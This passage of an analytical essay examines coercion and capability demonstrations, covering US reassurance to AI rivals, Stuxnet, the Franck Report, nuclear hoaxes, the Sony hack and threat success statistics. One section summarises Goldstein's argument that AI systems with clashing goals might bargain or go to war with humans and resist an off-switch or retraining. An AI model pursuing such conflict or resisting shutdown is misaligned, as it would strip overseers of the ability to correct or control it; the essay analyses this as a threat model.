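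The United States could instead try to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities or refuse to use them. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees and see serious obstacles to them. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would have to check that no secret system existed. A safe system might also help design a weapon, or a successor that lacks its limits.

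Some of their other proposals need no new technology. The United States could keep talking to its rivals and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more oversight of covert action and secret weapons programmes. None of these would reassure a frightened rival by itself, and some could backfire. New rules for AI-derived weapons, for example, might alarm rivals by suggesting that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

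The more ambitious ideas would cost the United States some of its freedom to act:

- It could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could destroy them if it attacked anyone. It would have to be unable to seize them back first.
- It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack. These would need to make up a large part of its arsenal, and neither side could be able to fool their sensors.
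- It could install a mechanism that disables important military data centres if it strikes first. A false alarm might then be disastrous.

Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today. They are more hopeful about the near term, because a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. In that case, reassurance may only need to reduce the rival's fear a little.

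If B puts each of those three chances at one-half, *d* is 12.5 per cent. In the earlier example, risking a serious war was justified only if *d* reached two-thirds, so A may need to do very little to prevent one. But cheap sabotage was justified at about 4 per cent, and *d* would still be about 6 per cent if A's assurances halved the last of the three chances. Such assurances therefore seem more likely to prevent an open attack than to stop covert interference.

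Private companies build most of the advanced AI in the United States, but their promises might not reassure anyone about the government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. These military researchers saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company that advertises an impressive system may therefore alarm foreign governments even if it makes no threat and wants nothing from them.

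### War between AI systems and people

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to conflict between AI systems and humans. Goldstein assumes the systems have goals that clash with human ones, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. The last assumption matters because much weaker systems would pose little danger and much stronger ones would not need to bargain.

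Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. They would have no earlier wars to learn from, and scores on AI capability tests don't measure either side's chance of victory. Many people might also assume that AI systems could never be more than obedient tools. A bluff could therefore be unusually effective, and a real demonstration might correct a dangerous mistake about who would win.

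A demonstration would not solve the commitment problem, and could make it worse. AI systems may improve quickly and in sudden jumps, so people would have reason to act before the next one. Some obvious compromises would change the balance of power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken AI systems in every later dispute, and letting them improve themselves would do the same to people. Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow. Better measurement seems to help only if growth is also limited, because accurate measurements of a rapidly growing power might only confirm to people that they were running out of time to act.

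Goldstein also worries that the two sides couldn't keep a war limited. Human enemies often spare each other's civilians or stop at a river or coastline because each has something similar to protect. AI systems might have no civilians, cities or territory. In Goldstein's illustrative game, both sides do best if both show restraint, but a side that holds back alone does worst. With the payoffs Goldstein gives, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

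Some of the remedies would give AI systems more to lose by granting them property rights, trade with people, political representation or even their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. The argument relies on analogies with human wars, and AI systems may never act together as one side. If they did, people would also struggle to make credible promises, because a government that made peace with the AI systems could hardly guarantee that its successors would never retrain them or switch them off.

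## What Stuxnet shows about demonstrated capabilities

Stuxnet is malware that broke centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, in the late 2000s. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel. All sides of the debate over cyber coercion cite it because it did physical damage at a guarded site whose control systems were not connected to the internet. But it is an awkward example for all of them because its makers tried to hide it and never told Iran what they wanted. It became public only because outsiders happened to find it.

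### Sabotage disguised as bad engineering

President George W. Bush disliked both obvious options for dealing with Natanz. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, recounts that Israel was pressing for an air strike, which could have started another war in the region, while talks might have failed and given Iran more time. Bush asked for a third option, and the military proposed a cyber operation, reportedly code-named Olympic Games.

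Centrifuges are tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for reactor fuel or bombs. Iran's model, the IR-1, was based on an obsolete European design and often broke on its own. Langner, an engineer who had helped decipher Stuxnet's code, explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that Iran coped by building centrifuges faster than they failed. Iran also had a protection system that isolated a broken centrifuge while the others kept running.

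Langner found two attacks. The first, which existed by 2007, raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while operators saw recorded readings from normal operation. The second, from about 2009, ran the rotors too fast and later slowed them almost to a stop. Both damaged the centrifuges gradually, although Langner thinks the attackers could have wrecked many at once.

Slow damage was easier to hide. If Iran had known about the attack, it would have repaired its systems, which is the cyber commitment problem again. Stuxnet's makers also wanted Iranian officials to lose faith in their own engineers. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) quotes an unnamed participant who said the aim was to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid, which is what happened". Iran reportedly fired scientists and shut down whole blocks of centrifuges while it looked for the cause.

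Much of this story comes from people who took part in the operation and had reason to think it clever. Iran was also fairly relaxed about broken centrifuges. Langner reproduces an official 2008 press photograph of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad touring the control room, where a screen plainly shows two centrifuges out of action.

### How it came to light

In June 2010 a security company in Belarus identified the malware, which had spread well beyond Natanz. It eventually infected about 100,000 computers worldwide. Analysts took longer to work out its purpose. That December, *The Stuxnet Computer Worm* (Kerr, Rollins and Theohary, 2010), a report for the US Congress, still described the actual target as unknown. By then Ahmadinejad had admitted that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges", though Iran did not confirm that the software was Stuxnet. In June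 2012 *The New York Times* published a detailed account based on interviews with officials. Neither the American nor the Israeli government has formally accepted responsibility.

Langner thinks that contractors carried Stuxnet to other clients on their laptops. Vićić and colleagues repeat the usual story that it escaped from Natanz because of a coding error, but Langner calls this technically impossible, because an infected controller did not hold the part of the malware that spreads. The malware also sent its makers details of the computers it infected, so they must have expected it to spread.

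Langner speculates that someone among the attackers saw advantages in discovery, since a superpower can't display malware in a military parade, but he concedes that nobody knows whether the attackers intended to be discovered. The second attack was cruder and easier to notice, which supports only the weaker claim that its makers had become less worried about getting caught. They had also given the malware an expiry date in 2012, which suggests that they still hoped to finish unnoticed.

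### How much damage it did

The best records of the centrifuges at Natanz come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used these records in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* to infer that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Normal losses could reach 10 per cent a year, but these machines failed over a much shorter period. Rotor speeds written into Stuxnet's code also matched those of the IR-1, the centrifuge model used at Natanz. However, Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the electrical equipment that Stuxnet targeted, and a batch of badly made centrifuges might have failed without sabotage.

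Iran kept accumulating enriched uranium despite the attack. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that monthly production rose from 80 to 120 kilograms during the attack. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of damage circumstantial and argued that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* says that Stuxnet made Iran more careful about protecting its nuclear sites and let it make progress quietly while the rest of the world believed it had suffered a major setback.

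Jon Lindsay, one of the two writers who named the cyber commitment problem, thought that Stuxnet had at best slowed enrichment for a while. Langner estimates a longer delay, two years, but gives no calculation. He says a more violent attack might have achieved no more, because in the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, enough to replace every working machine.

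Rising output doesn't prove that Stuxnet did nothing, because output might otherwise have risen faster. Albright and colleagues noted that production stayed far below what the centrifuges should have been able to produce, and that during 2010 the plant used more uranium to make the same amount of product. A later assessment by their institute, quoted in the Iran Times, found that the attack had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and slowed its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium.

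That fits the records better than either Barzashka's doubts or the early press estimates of a three-to-five-year delay. It also means *H* in the decision rule was small. A government determined to enrich uranium would hardly give up to avoid losing a thousand machines it could replace.

### Whether it was coercion

The Carnegie Endowment classes Stuxnet as preventive force, which seems right. Coercion leaves the victim a choice, but Iran had no chance to comply or bargain, because nobody had made a demand and it hadn't noticed the attacker.

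Bargaining over an end to the attack would also have been difficult. According to Langner, the malware had no way to switch off the code already running on Iran's controllers. An attacker who promised to stop would probably have had to tell the Iranians where to find that code, giving up the capability before receiving anything in return.

Lindsay's 2013 article *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* treated the case as a test of ideas about cyber war, and concluded that such attacks are harder than people assume and slightly favour strong states over weak ones. Lindsay (2025), in *Age of deception*, reinterprets it as secret diplomacy, arguing that the United States used the operation to dissuade Israel from starting a preventive war and to encourage Iran to negotiate. Healey (2026), in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, a mostly admiring review of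 the book's case studies, finds the later interpretation more convincing.

If so, the audience that mattered most was an ally. Israel reportedly helped build Stuxnet, so its leaders could see the sabotage working and had less reason to fear that waiting would end in an Iranian bomb. This corresponds to a lower *d* in the earlier example of a state deciding whether to attack a rival's project. A capability can therefore influence a government that has seen it privately, even if nobody makes a threat. How much Stuxnet influenced Israel is uncertain, because American opposition and the difficulty of the mission also discouraged an air strike.

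### How hidden sabotage could help a coercer

Vićić and colleagues accept that nobody can give in to an attack they haven't noticed. In their model, an open threat of sanctions does the coercing, and hidden sabotage makes the target's project look less likely to succeed. They call this clandestine distortion. The game has a sender, which wants the project stopped, and a target, which is pursuing it:

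1. Chance decides whether the sender is good or bad at sabotage, which determines what an attack costs it. Only the sender knows which. The target believes with probability *p* that the sender is bad at it.
2. The sender decides whether to threaten sanctions and whether to carry out sabotage.
3. The target learns of any threat and sees a signal, *θ*, of its chance of success. Without sabotage, *θ* equals the true chance, *b*. With sabotage, *θ = b / (1 + γ)*, where *γ* measures how badly the attack distorts the signal. Nothing physically breaks.
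4. The target gives up or carries on. If it carries on, it suffers any threatened sanctions, which cost it *S*, and gains *V* if the project succeeds. If it gives up, it gets nothing and avoids the sanctions.

The sender benefits if the project ends or fails, but it also bears a cost if it imposes sanctions. Vićić and colleagues focus on an equilibrium in which both types of sender threaten sanctions but only the type skilled at sabotage uses it. This happens when the benefit of sabotage exceeds its cost to a skilled sender but not its cost to an unskilled one.

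The target can't tell whether a poor result is genuine, so it allows for both possibilities and estimates its chance of success as

*pθ + (1 − p)(1 + γ)θ*

It gives up when that chance, multiplied by *V*, is less than *S*, which means when

*θ < S / (V × [p + (1 − p)(1 + γ)])*

Suppose the project is worth 100, sanctions would cost 30, and sabotage halves the apparent chance of success, so *γ* is 1. If sabotage were impossible, the target would give up any project with less than a 30 per cent chance of success. The table shows what happens when sabotage is possible.

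| Target's belief that the sender is good at sabotage | Without sabotage, gives up if the true chance is below | With sabotage, gives up if the true chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 55% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 16% | 32% |
| Nearly 100% | 15% | 30% |

Sabotage works best against an unsuspecting target, which in the first row abandons projects that were more likely than not to succeed. As the target grows more suspicious, it corrects for the distortion, and by the last row the sender does no better than if sabotage had never existed. But the sender has to keep paying for attacks, because if it stopped, the target would still assume that its results were twice as good as they looked, and would give up only if the true chance of success was below 15 per cent.

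If a sender can't carry out sabotage but the target thinks it might be able to, the sender does worse in every row than it would in a world without sabotage. Vićić and colleagues conclude that states should keep this kind of capability secret and be careful about encouraging others to believe they have capabilities that they lack.

This conflicts with the usual reason for a demonstration, which is to help the coercer by raising *q* in the decision rule. Hidden sabotage helps by lowering *D*, because the target thinks the project it is giving up would probably have failed. A coercer who reveals its skill at sabotage raises *q* but loses some of the reduction in *D*.

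The formula makes the target slightly too trusting. It keeps the target's belief about the sender the same whatever signal the target receives, although a poor result is some evidence of sabotage. If every true chance of success was equally likely to begin with, a target in the second row that took this into account would give up under sabotage below 36 per cent, not 40, so the effect remains but is smaller. The model also assumes that sanctions never follow compliance, so it leaves out the problem of assurance.

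### What exposure changed

Stuxnet itself was soon useless against Iran. Security companies published detailed analyses of the code within months. In November 2010, Iran briefly stopped enrichment at Natanz without saying why, possibly to clean its computers. It had already started replacing the broken centrifuges. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) describes hundreds of new ones arriving at the plant despite sanctions on nuclear equipment. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

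Iranian officials also became much quicker to suspect sabotage, as the model predicts. They blamed Israel for a fire at Natanz in 2020, and Israel's defence minister replied that Israel was not behind everything that happened in Iran. After a blackout there in 2021, Iran's foreign minister said the attack would strengthen Iran's position in nuclear talks and that Iran would install more advanced centrifuges. These incidents are only a loose test of the model, because a fire or a blackout is obvious and does not covertly distort anyone's estimate of success.

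Vićić and colleagues also discuss North Korea, where Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered an inquiry into possible American sabotage after a series of failed missile tests. Kim publicly celebrated the missile scientists and built apartment towers for them, whereas Iran had fired people. The contrast is suggestive, but experts disagree about whether the United States ever sabotaged the missiles. If it didn't, North Korea's later success isn't evidence of how well suspicion protects a target.

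According to the Cato Institute, Iran responded to Stuxnet with several waves of attacks on American banks and one attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The 2012 Aramco attack used malware to erase the company's hard drives. Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, called it probably the most destructive attack on a private company up to then. Aanonsen writes that Western scholars also commonly trace Iran's investment in cyber forces to Stuxnet. Both claims are plausible, but the United States and Europe were tightening sanctions in the same years, which gave Iran another reason to retaliate.

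Other states could also study the code. Albright and colleagues worried in 2010 that someone would adapt it to attack American power grids. Langner thought copying the exact code mattered less than learning the method, which would work against many kinds of industrial equipment and did not require a state's resources. Langner counted about thirty countries with offensive cyber programmes in 2013. Even without the code, they now knew that such an attack could work.

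Stuxnet may have impressed these onlookers more than it impressed Iran. Langner thought its largest effects were in Washington, where the government was spending heavily on cyber forces. Aanonsen argues that scholars and officials based their idea of what cyber weapons are good for largely on this one operation, including fears of a "cyber Pearl Harbour" that most specialists now consider exaggerated. A demonstration can shape general expectations for years without helping its makers get anything from their target.

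### The nuclear talks

Iran agreed to freeze parts of its nuclear programme in November 2013 and accepted much stricter limits in 2015. Vićić and colleagues suggest that Stuxnet helped bring this about. In their account, Iran had shown little interest in negotiating before 2007, became more willing once its centrifuges began to fail, and was talking secretly to the Obama administration before learning of the sabotage. They admit nobody can know whether the talks would have started anyway.

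Iran had negotiated before Stuxnet. In 2003 it agreed to suspend enrichment at the request of Britain, France and Germany, although Langner suspects it used the pause to solve technical problems. In the same year, the Cato Institute reports, it secretly offered the United States intrusive inspections in exchange for an end to American hostility. Iran had 164 working centrifuges at the time, and the 2015 agreement let it keep 5,060. If Stuxnet was meant to extract better terms, it doesn't seem to have done so.

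The order of events also fits the model poorly. By 2013 Iran had known for about three years that sabotage explained some of its failures, so its leaders should have regained confidence in their engineers. Vićić and colleagues reply that the talks had developed their own momentum by then. But Iran kept adding centrifuges until the interim agreement. That looks more like the behaviour of a government improving its bargaining position than of one that doubted its programme. Trita Parsi, who interviewed Iranian officials, concluded that Iran expanded the programme to show that pressure would fail unless the West also made concessions.

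Sanctions and diplomacy explain more of the eventual nuclear deal with Iran than Stuxnet does. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, and the following year Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on easing the country's isolation. The United States had also accepted that Iran would keep some enrichment. Under the deal, Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for sanctions relief that it could observe and measure.

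Stuxnet most plausibly helped by giving sanctions and diplomacy more time. According to Vićić and colleagues, Obama told aides that if the operation failed, Israel might attack before those efforts could work. A modest delay at Natanz and Israel's willingness to wait could therefore have mattered even if Iranian leaders never doubted their engineers.

Vićić and colleagues contrast Stuxnet with the 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites. The bombing did far more damage, but afterwards Iran's foreign minister refused to stop enrichment or hold direct talks. They think the doubt Stuxnet created may have achieved what the bombing could not. The comparison leaves out the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal, which could explain the refusal just as well.

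### Where the rival views stand

Exposure ended Stuxnet's usefulness against Natanz, which supports the claim that cyber capabilities are perishable. But its makers had already used versions of it for about three years. It had high stealth in Axelrod and Iliev's terms, so using it repeatedly made sense, and it was discovered by chance after it had done most of its damage. The case therefore shows that a secret attack can be quite valuable before anyone finds it, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the United States had revealed the same capability to support a threat.

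Iran's later behaviour gives some support to Neuman and Poznansky's argument that revealing one capability can prove there are more. Once Iranian officials knew about Stuxnet, they suspected foreign sabotage even without malware as evidence, so *q* had evidently risen for capabilities they had never seen. However, nobody used this belief to make a demand at the time. Iran's recorded reactions were repairs, suspicion and probably retaliation, none of which helps a coercer.

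Stuxnet has little bearing on Jun's argument about encryption, since no key can repair a broken centrifuge.

Stuxnet fits the argument about assurance better than most writers have noticed. In May 2010, while Stuxnet was active, Iran agreed, with help from Turkey and Brazil, to send much of its low-enriched uranium abroad. The United States rejected the arrangement and obtained new UN sanctions in June. Looking back, Iranian leaders could reasonably have concluded that concessions would not stop the sabotage. In that case *r* and *s* were about equal, and under the decision rule they had no reason to concede anything because of the sabotage. There is no public evidence that they reasoned this way, and they signed a nuclear deal in 2015.

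## Other threats and demonstrations since 1945

Stuxnet came without a demand, so it is a poor test of coercion. In many other cases, someone made or planned to make a demand and had to decide what to demonstrate first.

### The proposal to demonstrate the atomic bomb

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago finished a report to the US Secretary of War. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed exploding an atomic bomb in front of representatives of the United Nations, on "the desert or a barren island". The United States could then give Japan an ultimatum, and use the bomb on Japan only if the other Allies and the American public agreed.

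The Franck Report of June 1945 was concerned more with securing an international agreement to ban nuclear weapons after the war than with Japan. It doubted that other countries would trust America's assurances if America had built such a weapon in secret and then used it without warning. Even if no agreement was possible, the report gave a reason to wait, which was that using the bomb would start an arms race sooner. It also doubted that the first few bombs would break Japan's will, since ordinary bombing had already burnt down most of its large cities.

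Five days later, four senior physicists who advised the government rejected the idea. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that their fellow scientists were divided, but said they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They also wanted the United States to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the work before using the bomb. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, the government's Interim Committee agreed with the physicists on 21 June. It wanted to use the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings.

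The physicists did not explain in their two-page recommendation why a demonstration would fail, but one of the four, Arthur Compton, later recalled the objections that officials and scientists had discussed at the end of May. The bomb might be a dud, and a failure after a public announcement would encourage Japan to fight on. If the Americans named a place in Japan, the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move prisoners of war there. An explosion on neutral ground might not impress Japan's military leaders. Bombs were also scarce, so a demonstration would have used a large part of the arsenal.

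The test in New Mexico on 16 July removed much of the worry about a dud, at least for the plutonium design, but the committee had already decided. The shortage of bombs was a stronger objection because it was real. The physicists asked what would end the war, while the Chicago scientists mostly asked what would make the world safer afterwards, so the physicists' answer doesn't refute the Chicago scientists' answer.

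Even the real attacks may not have forced Japan to surrender. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. On 9 August the Soviet Union entered the war and the United States bombed Nagasaki, and Japan surrendered on 14 August. Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* also mentions the blockade that had cut Japan off from outside supplies. Historians disagree about how much each of these mattered. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives most weight to the Soviet attack, because Japanese leaders had hoped that Moscow would help them negotiate better terms. Sadao Asada and Richard Frank give more weight to the bombs. Because the bombings and the Soviet attack all came within four days, it's hard to see what evidence could settle the matter.

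Hiroshima also didn't show Japanese leaders how many bombs the United States had. The navy's chief of staff argued that it could not have many more. The war minister told his colleagues that it might have a hundred, a number that came from a captured American pilot who knew nothing about the subject. Destroying a city had proved that the United States had the bomb and was willing to use it, but not that it had others in reserve. Japan's first offer to surrender, on 10 August, asked the Allies to preserve the emperor's authority, so assurances about what would follow surrender mattered too. An explosion on an empty island would have been weaker evidence of resolve, and no better evidence of a reserve of bombs or of how the Allies would treat the emperor. It probably wouldn't have ended the war by itself, though nobody can say what it might have done combined with the Soviet attack and a clear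 promise about the emperor.

### Nuclear blackmail in the 1970s

In 1970 the city of Orlando, Florida, received a letter whose writer claimed to have a nuclear bomb and demanded $1 million. The letter included a drawing of a hydrogen bomb. Officials took it seriously because the drawing looked plausible and the Atomic Energy Commission could not rule out that nuclear material was missing. The police eventually traced the letter to a 14-year-old boy.

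In 1974 someone threatened to set off a nuclear device in Boston unless the authorities paid $200,000. Government scientists rushed to help the FBI search the city, but they were badly organised. Nobody came to collect the money, and the threat turned out to be another hoax. The government then set up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, a group of scientists and technicians who could travel quickly to a threatened city with radiation detectors.

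Searching a city every time a threatening letter arrived would have been expensive, so in the late 1970s the government also started a programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to assess the threats. Its analysts asked whether the device described could work, whether the writer could realistically have built and delivered it, and how determined the writer seemed from the wording. The first two questions help to estimate *q* in the decision rule, and the third helps to estimate *r*.

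The rule also explains why threats that were obviously unlikely to be real were still hard to ignore. Suppose a nuclear explosion would do $10 billion of damage, there is one chance in 10,000 that the bomb is real, and *r − s* is 0.5. Avoiding the threat is then worth $500,000, more than the Boston letter demanded. But paying would also invite more letters, which cost almost nothing to write. Assessment is a better use of the money because it can lower *q* without rewarding anyone for making a threat.

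In 1979 a worker at a nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, stole about 66 kilograms of low-enriched uranium powder. He sent the plant's manager a sample, demanded $100,000 and threatened to scatter the powder in a city. The sample proved the theft, but nobody could have made a bomb from that material. It also led investigators to look for someone with access to the plant, and the FBI soon arrested him. Convincing evidence of a capability can therefore help investigators identify the sender, a risk that is smaller for a hoaxer who sends only a drawing.

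### North Korea and Sony Pictures

In June 2014 North Korea threatened "merciless" retaliation over *The Interview*, a Sony comedy about a plot to assassinate Kim Jong Un. In November hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and began publishing its files, including salaries, private emails and employees' personal data. An early message asked for money. In December the hackers demanded that Sony drop the film, and on 16 December they threatened violence against cinemas that showed it.

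The large American cinema chains pulled out, and the next day Sony cancelled the Christmas release. *This Comedy Writes its Own Sequel as Tragedy* (2014), a commentary published that day, called it "the first major and successful use of cyber" to change an actor's behaviour so publicly. On 19 December the FBI blamed North Korea, and President Barack Obama criticised Sony's decision. The commentary's assessment proved slightly premature, because four days later Sony announced that it would show the film in a small number of cinemas after all. Sony also released the film online.

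*On Cyber Coercion* (Sharp, 2017) argues that North Korea's operation against Sony mostly worked anyway. In this account, cyber operations coerce by inflicting losses and destabilising the target's leadership until giving in does less harm than resisting. The operation changed how Sony released the film, reduced its audience, did $80 million of damage, and led a senior executive to step down. The United States responded with new sanctions on North Korea, which were mostly symbolic.

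The claim about the audience is based on a rough estimate. About two million people watched the film online over the holiday weekend, and perhaps another million saw it in cinemas. An ordinary release on 2,000 screens would have drawn 3.6 million, assuming that the cinemas were half full. If they had been only 40 per cent full, it would have drawn 2.9 million, and the attack would have slightly increased the audience. A cinema owners' association expected the film to lose Sony $30 million, which is better evidence for Sharp's view.

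The damage and the executive's departure were harm that the hackers did to Sony, not concessions by Sony. A coercer can do a great deal of harm without getting what it asked for. Sony's concession was to cancel the release, and it partly reversed that decision within a week.

Researchers disagree about whether North Korea's operation against Sony succeeded. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness count it as a failure in *Cyber Strategy* because the outcome "was not what North Korea intended". In a review of the book, Newsome (2018) objects that the distributors gave in, then Sony did, and other producers became more wary of films that might upset governments. It seems fairest to call the operation a partial success, because North Korea kept the film out of most cinemas but didn't suppress it.

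It is less clear that the hack made the later threat believable. Breaking into a film studio's network was little evidence that the hackers could attack cinemas across the United States, and the Department of Homeland Security said it knew of no credible plot. That same month, hackers who had stolen documents in South Korea threatened reactors there, and Conti later attacked Costa Rica's ministries and talked of overthrowing the government. In both cases the threat went beyond what the attackers had demonstrated, and the target refused their demands.

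The outcomes probably differed because South Korea would have had to shut three reactors to comply, whereas a cinema chain only had to show a different film at Christmas. When *D* is that small, a low *q* can be enough to make the target comply. The hackers threatened the cinemas, which had the least reason to resist, and Sony couldn't hold out alone because it needed them to show the film.

### How often military threats work

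Political scientists have tried to measure how often threats succeed by counting them. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. It excludes deterrent threats, threats made during a war, and threats by or against non-state groups. The target complied in full in 87 episodes (41 per cent).

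Sechser also recorded whether the coercer mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres after making the threat. Threats succeeded in 81 of 162 episodes (50 per cent) with such a display and in 6 of 48 (12.5 per cent) without one.

The displays may not have caused all of this large difference. A government that goes to the expense of mobilising probably already cares more about the dispute, and the 48 threats without a display may include many half-hearted attempts. These displays also differed from revealing a secret weapon, because most states already knew that their neighbours had armies and learned from the display that those armies were being mobilised.

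Fearon's distinction between sunk costs and tied hands suggests two reasons why mobilising might help. Post's *Strength in Signals* (2014) found that targets complied more often when a display tied the coercer's hands, but that larger sunk costs made no difference. Post and Sechser's *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining* later used new data to confirm that mobilisation makes compellent threats more effective, but found that it probably does so by changing the local balance of military power, not by making it politically harder to back down. Slantchev had argued that mobilisation has both a signalling and a military effect, and this finding suggests that the military effect accounts for most of mobilisation's benefit.

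If that is right, trying to coerce with a demonstration alone looks less promising. Moving troops to a border makes the threatened invasion easier to carry out, while a test on a distant range or a published result doesn't put anything in position for an attack.

### Nuclear weapons and compellence

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of whether a proven capability is enough to make a threat credible, since hardly anyone doubts what they can do. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argued that they are poor tools of compellence. They can't seize a disputed province without ruining it, and using them would bring the coercer sanctions, isolation and new enemies. A coercer's stakes are seldom high enough to justify those consequences, although they may be for a state defending its own survival. In the decision rule, *H* is enormous and *q* is close to 1, but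 *r* is tiny.

Their later chapter, *Standoffs*, tests the argument on Sechser's collection with a stricter definition of success, which requires that the target meet every demand and that the coercer not have used force. It also counts each coercing state separately when several act together, which gives 242 pairs of coercer and target. Nuclear-armed coercers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and others 32 per cent. When only the coercer had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 per cent.

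Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically reliable difference between the success rates of nuclear and non-nuclear coercers after allowing for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces and other factors. The data show only that nuclear weapons don't noticeably help threats succeed, not that they make threats fail. The successes are also very few. Nuclear-armed states appear ten times on the list of successes, but several acted jointly, so there were only seven separate crises. Only two of these, Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962, involved even an implied nuclear threat.

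One objection is that nuclear states might make demands that targets are more likely to resist. *Standoffs* presents evidence against this. Only 51 per cent of demands by nuclear-armed coercers concerned territory or leadership, the issues that states usually care about most, compared with 72 per cent for other coercers. Some of the failures involved demands that the target could have met with little sacrifice. For example, North Korea refused to release the crew of the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, and Iran refused to release the American embassy hostages in 1979. A model that estimated both who makes threats and which threats succeed gave similar results.

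This doesn't fully answer the objection. An opponent who picks a quarrel with a nuclear power has presumably already considered its weapons and decided to go ahead. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, build their theory around this point. They expect a nuclear advantage to help mainly when the two sides hadn't taken it into account before the crisis. They find that nuclear compellence succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and think the successes generally fit the theory. A newly revealed capability might therefore have more influence than one that has been known about for years, but the benefit would be temporary.

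### How often cyber operations win concessions

Valeriano, Jensen and Maness have kept the main count of cyber operations between rival states. The headline rate has fallen with each version:

- The book *Cyber Strategy* reported concessions in 5.7 per cent of 192 episodes, which is 11.
- Valeriano and Jensen (2019), in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, found 11 concessions among 272 operations from 2000 to 2016, or 4 per cent.
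- Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, which covers 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, gives a rate of 2.8 per cent, or about 12.

The number of concessions has barely changed. The rate fell because the researchers found many more operations that won no concessions, so the lower rate is not evidence that cyber coercion has become less effective.

Newsome mainly objects that most of these operations never tried to win a concession. Spying makes up 61 per cent of the 433 incidents, and a spy can succeed without the target noticing. Even if all 12 concessions came from the roughly 170 other incidents, the rate would only be about 7 per cent, but many of those incidents probably involved no demand either. Sechser counted explicit demands, so comparing his 41 per cent with this 2.8 per cent provides very little evidence about whether armies coerce better than hackers.

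The few successes give little support to the view that cyber tools can coerce by themselves. All 11 concessions that Valeriano and Jensen counted also involved diplomacy, sanctions, military threats or other pressure. Most came from long American campaigns against foreign spying, usually by China or Russia, and some were only temporary.

| What the researchers counted | Successes | Cases | Rate |
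|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit military demands, full compliance (Sechser) | 87 | 210 | 41% |
| The same, with a military display | 81 | 162 | 50% |
| The same, without a display | 6 | 48 | 12.5% |
| Demands by nuclear-armed states, full compliance without force (*Standoffs*) | 10 | about 50 | 20% |
| Cyber operations between rivals, 2000–2016, any concession (Valeriano and Jensen) | 11 | 272 | 4% |
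| Cyber incidents between rivals, 2000–2020, any concession (Modern War Institute) | about 12 | 433 | 2.8% |

### Threats that leave no trace

All of these counts depend on what became public. They may miss threats that worked early, because the target gave way before anyone made an explicit demand. They may also miss private threats. If a government quietly complied with the kind of secret message that Neuman and Poznansky proposed, both sides would have good reason not to disclose it.

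Failed threats are often easier to see than successful ones, since an attack may follow. Suppose coercers make 100 threats and half work. If all 50 failures become public but only 20 of the successes do, a researcher will find 70 threats and a success rate of 29 per cent. The bias can also run the other way, because a target may ignore a bluff and the coercer may drop the matter without anyone else hearing of it. Researchers can't simply adjust the published rates upwards without knowing how many cases of each kind are missing.

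Success rates also depend on how much coercers demand, and Sechser's bargaining model shows how large the distortion can be. A coercer that can't tell whether the target is tough, meaning that war would cost it little, or weak can make a modest demand that either type would accept, or a larger one that only a weak target would accept. It should gamble on the larger demand when the chance that the target is tough is below

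*(weak target's cost − tough target's cost) / (coercer's cost + weak target's cost)*

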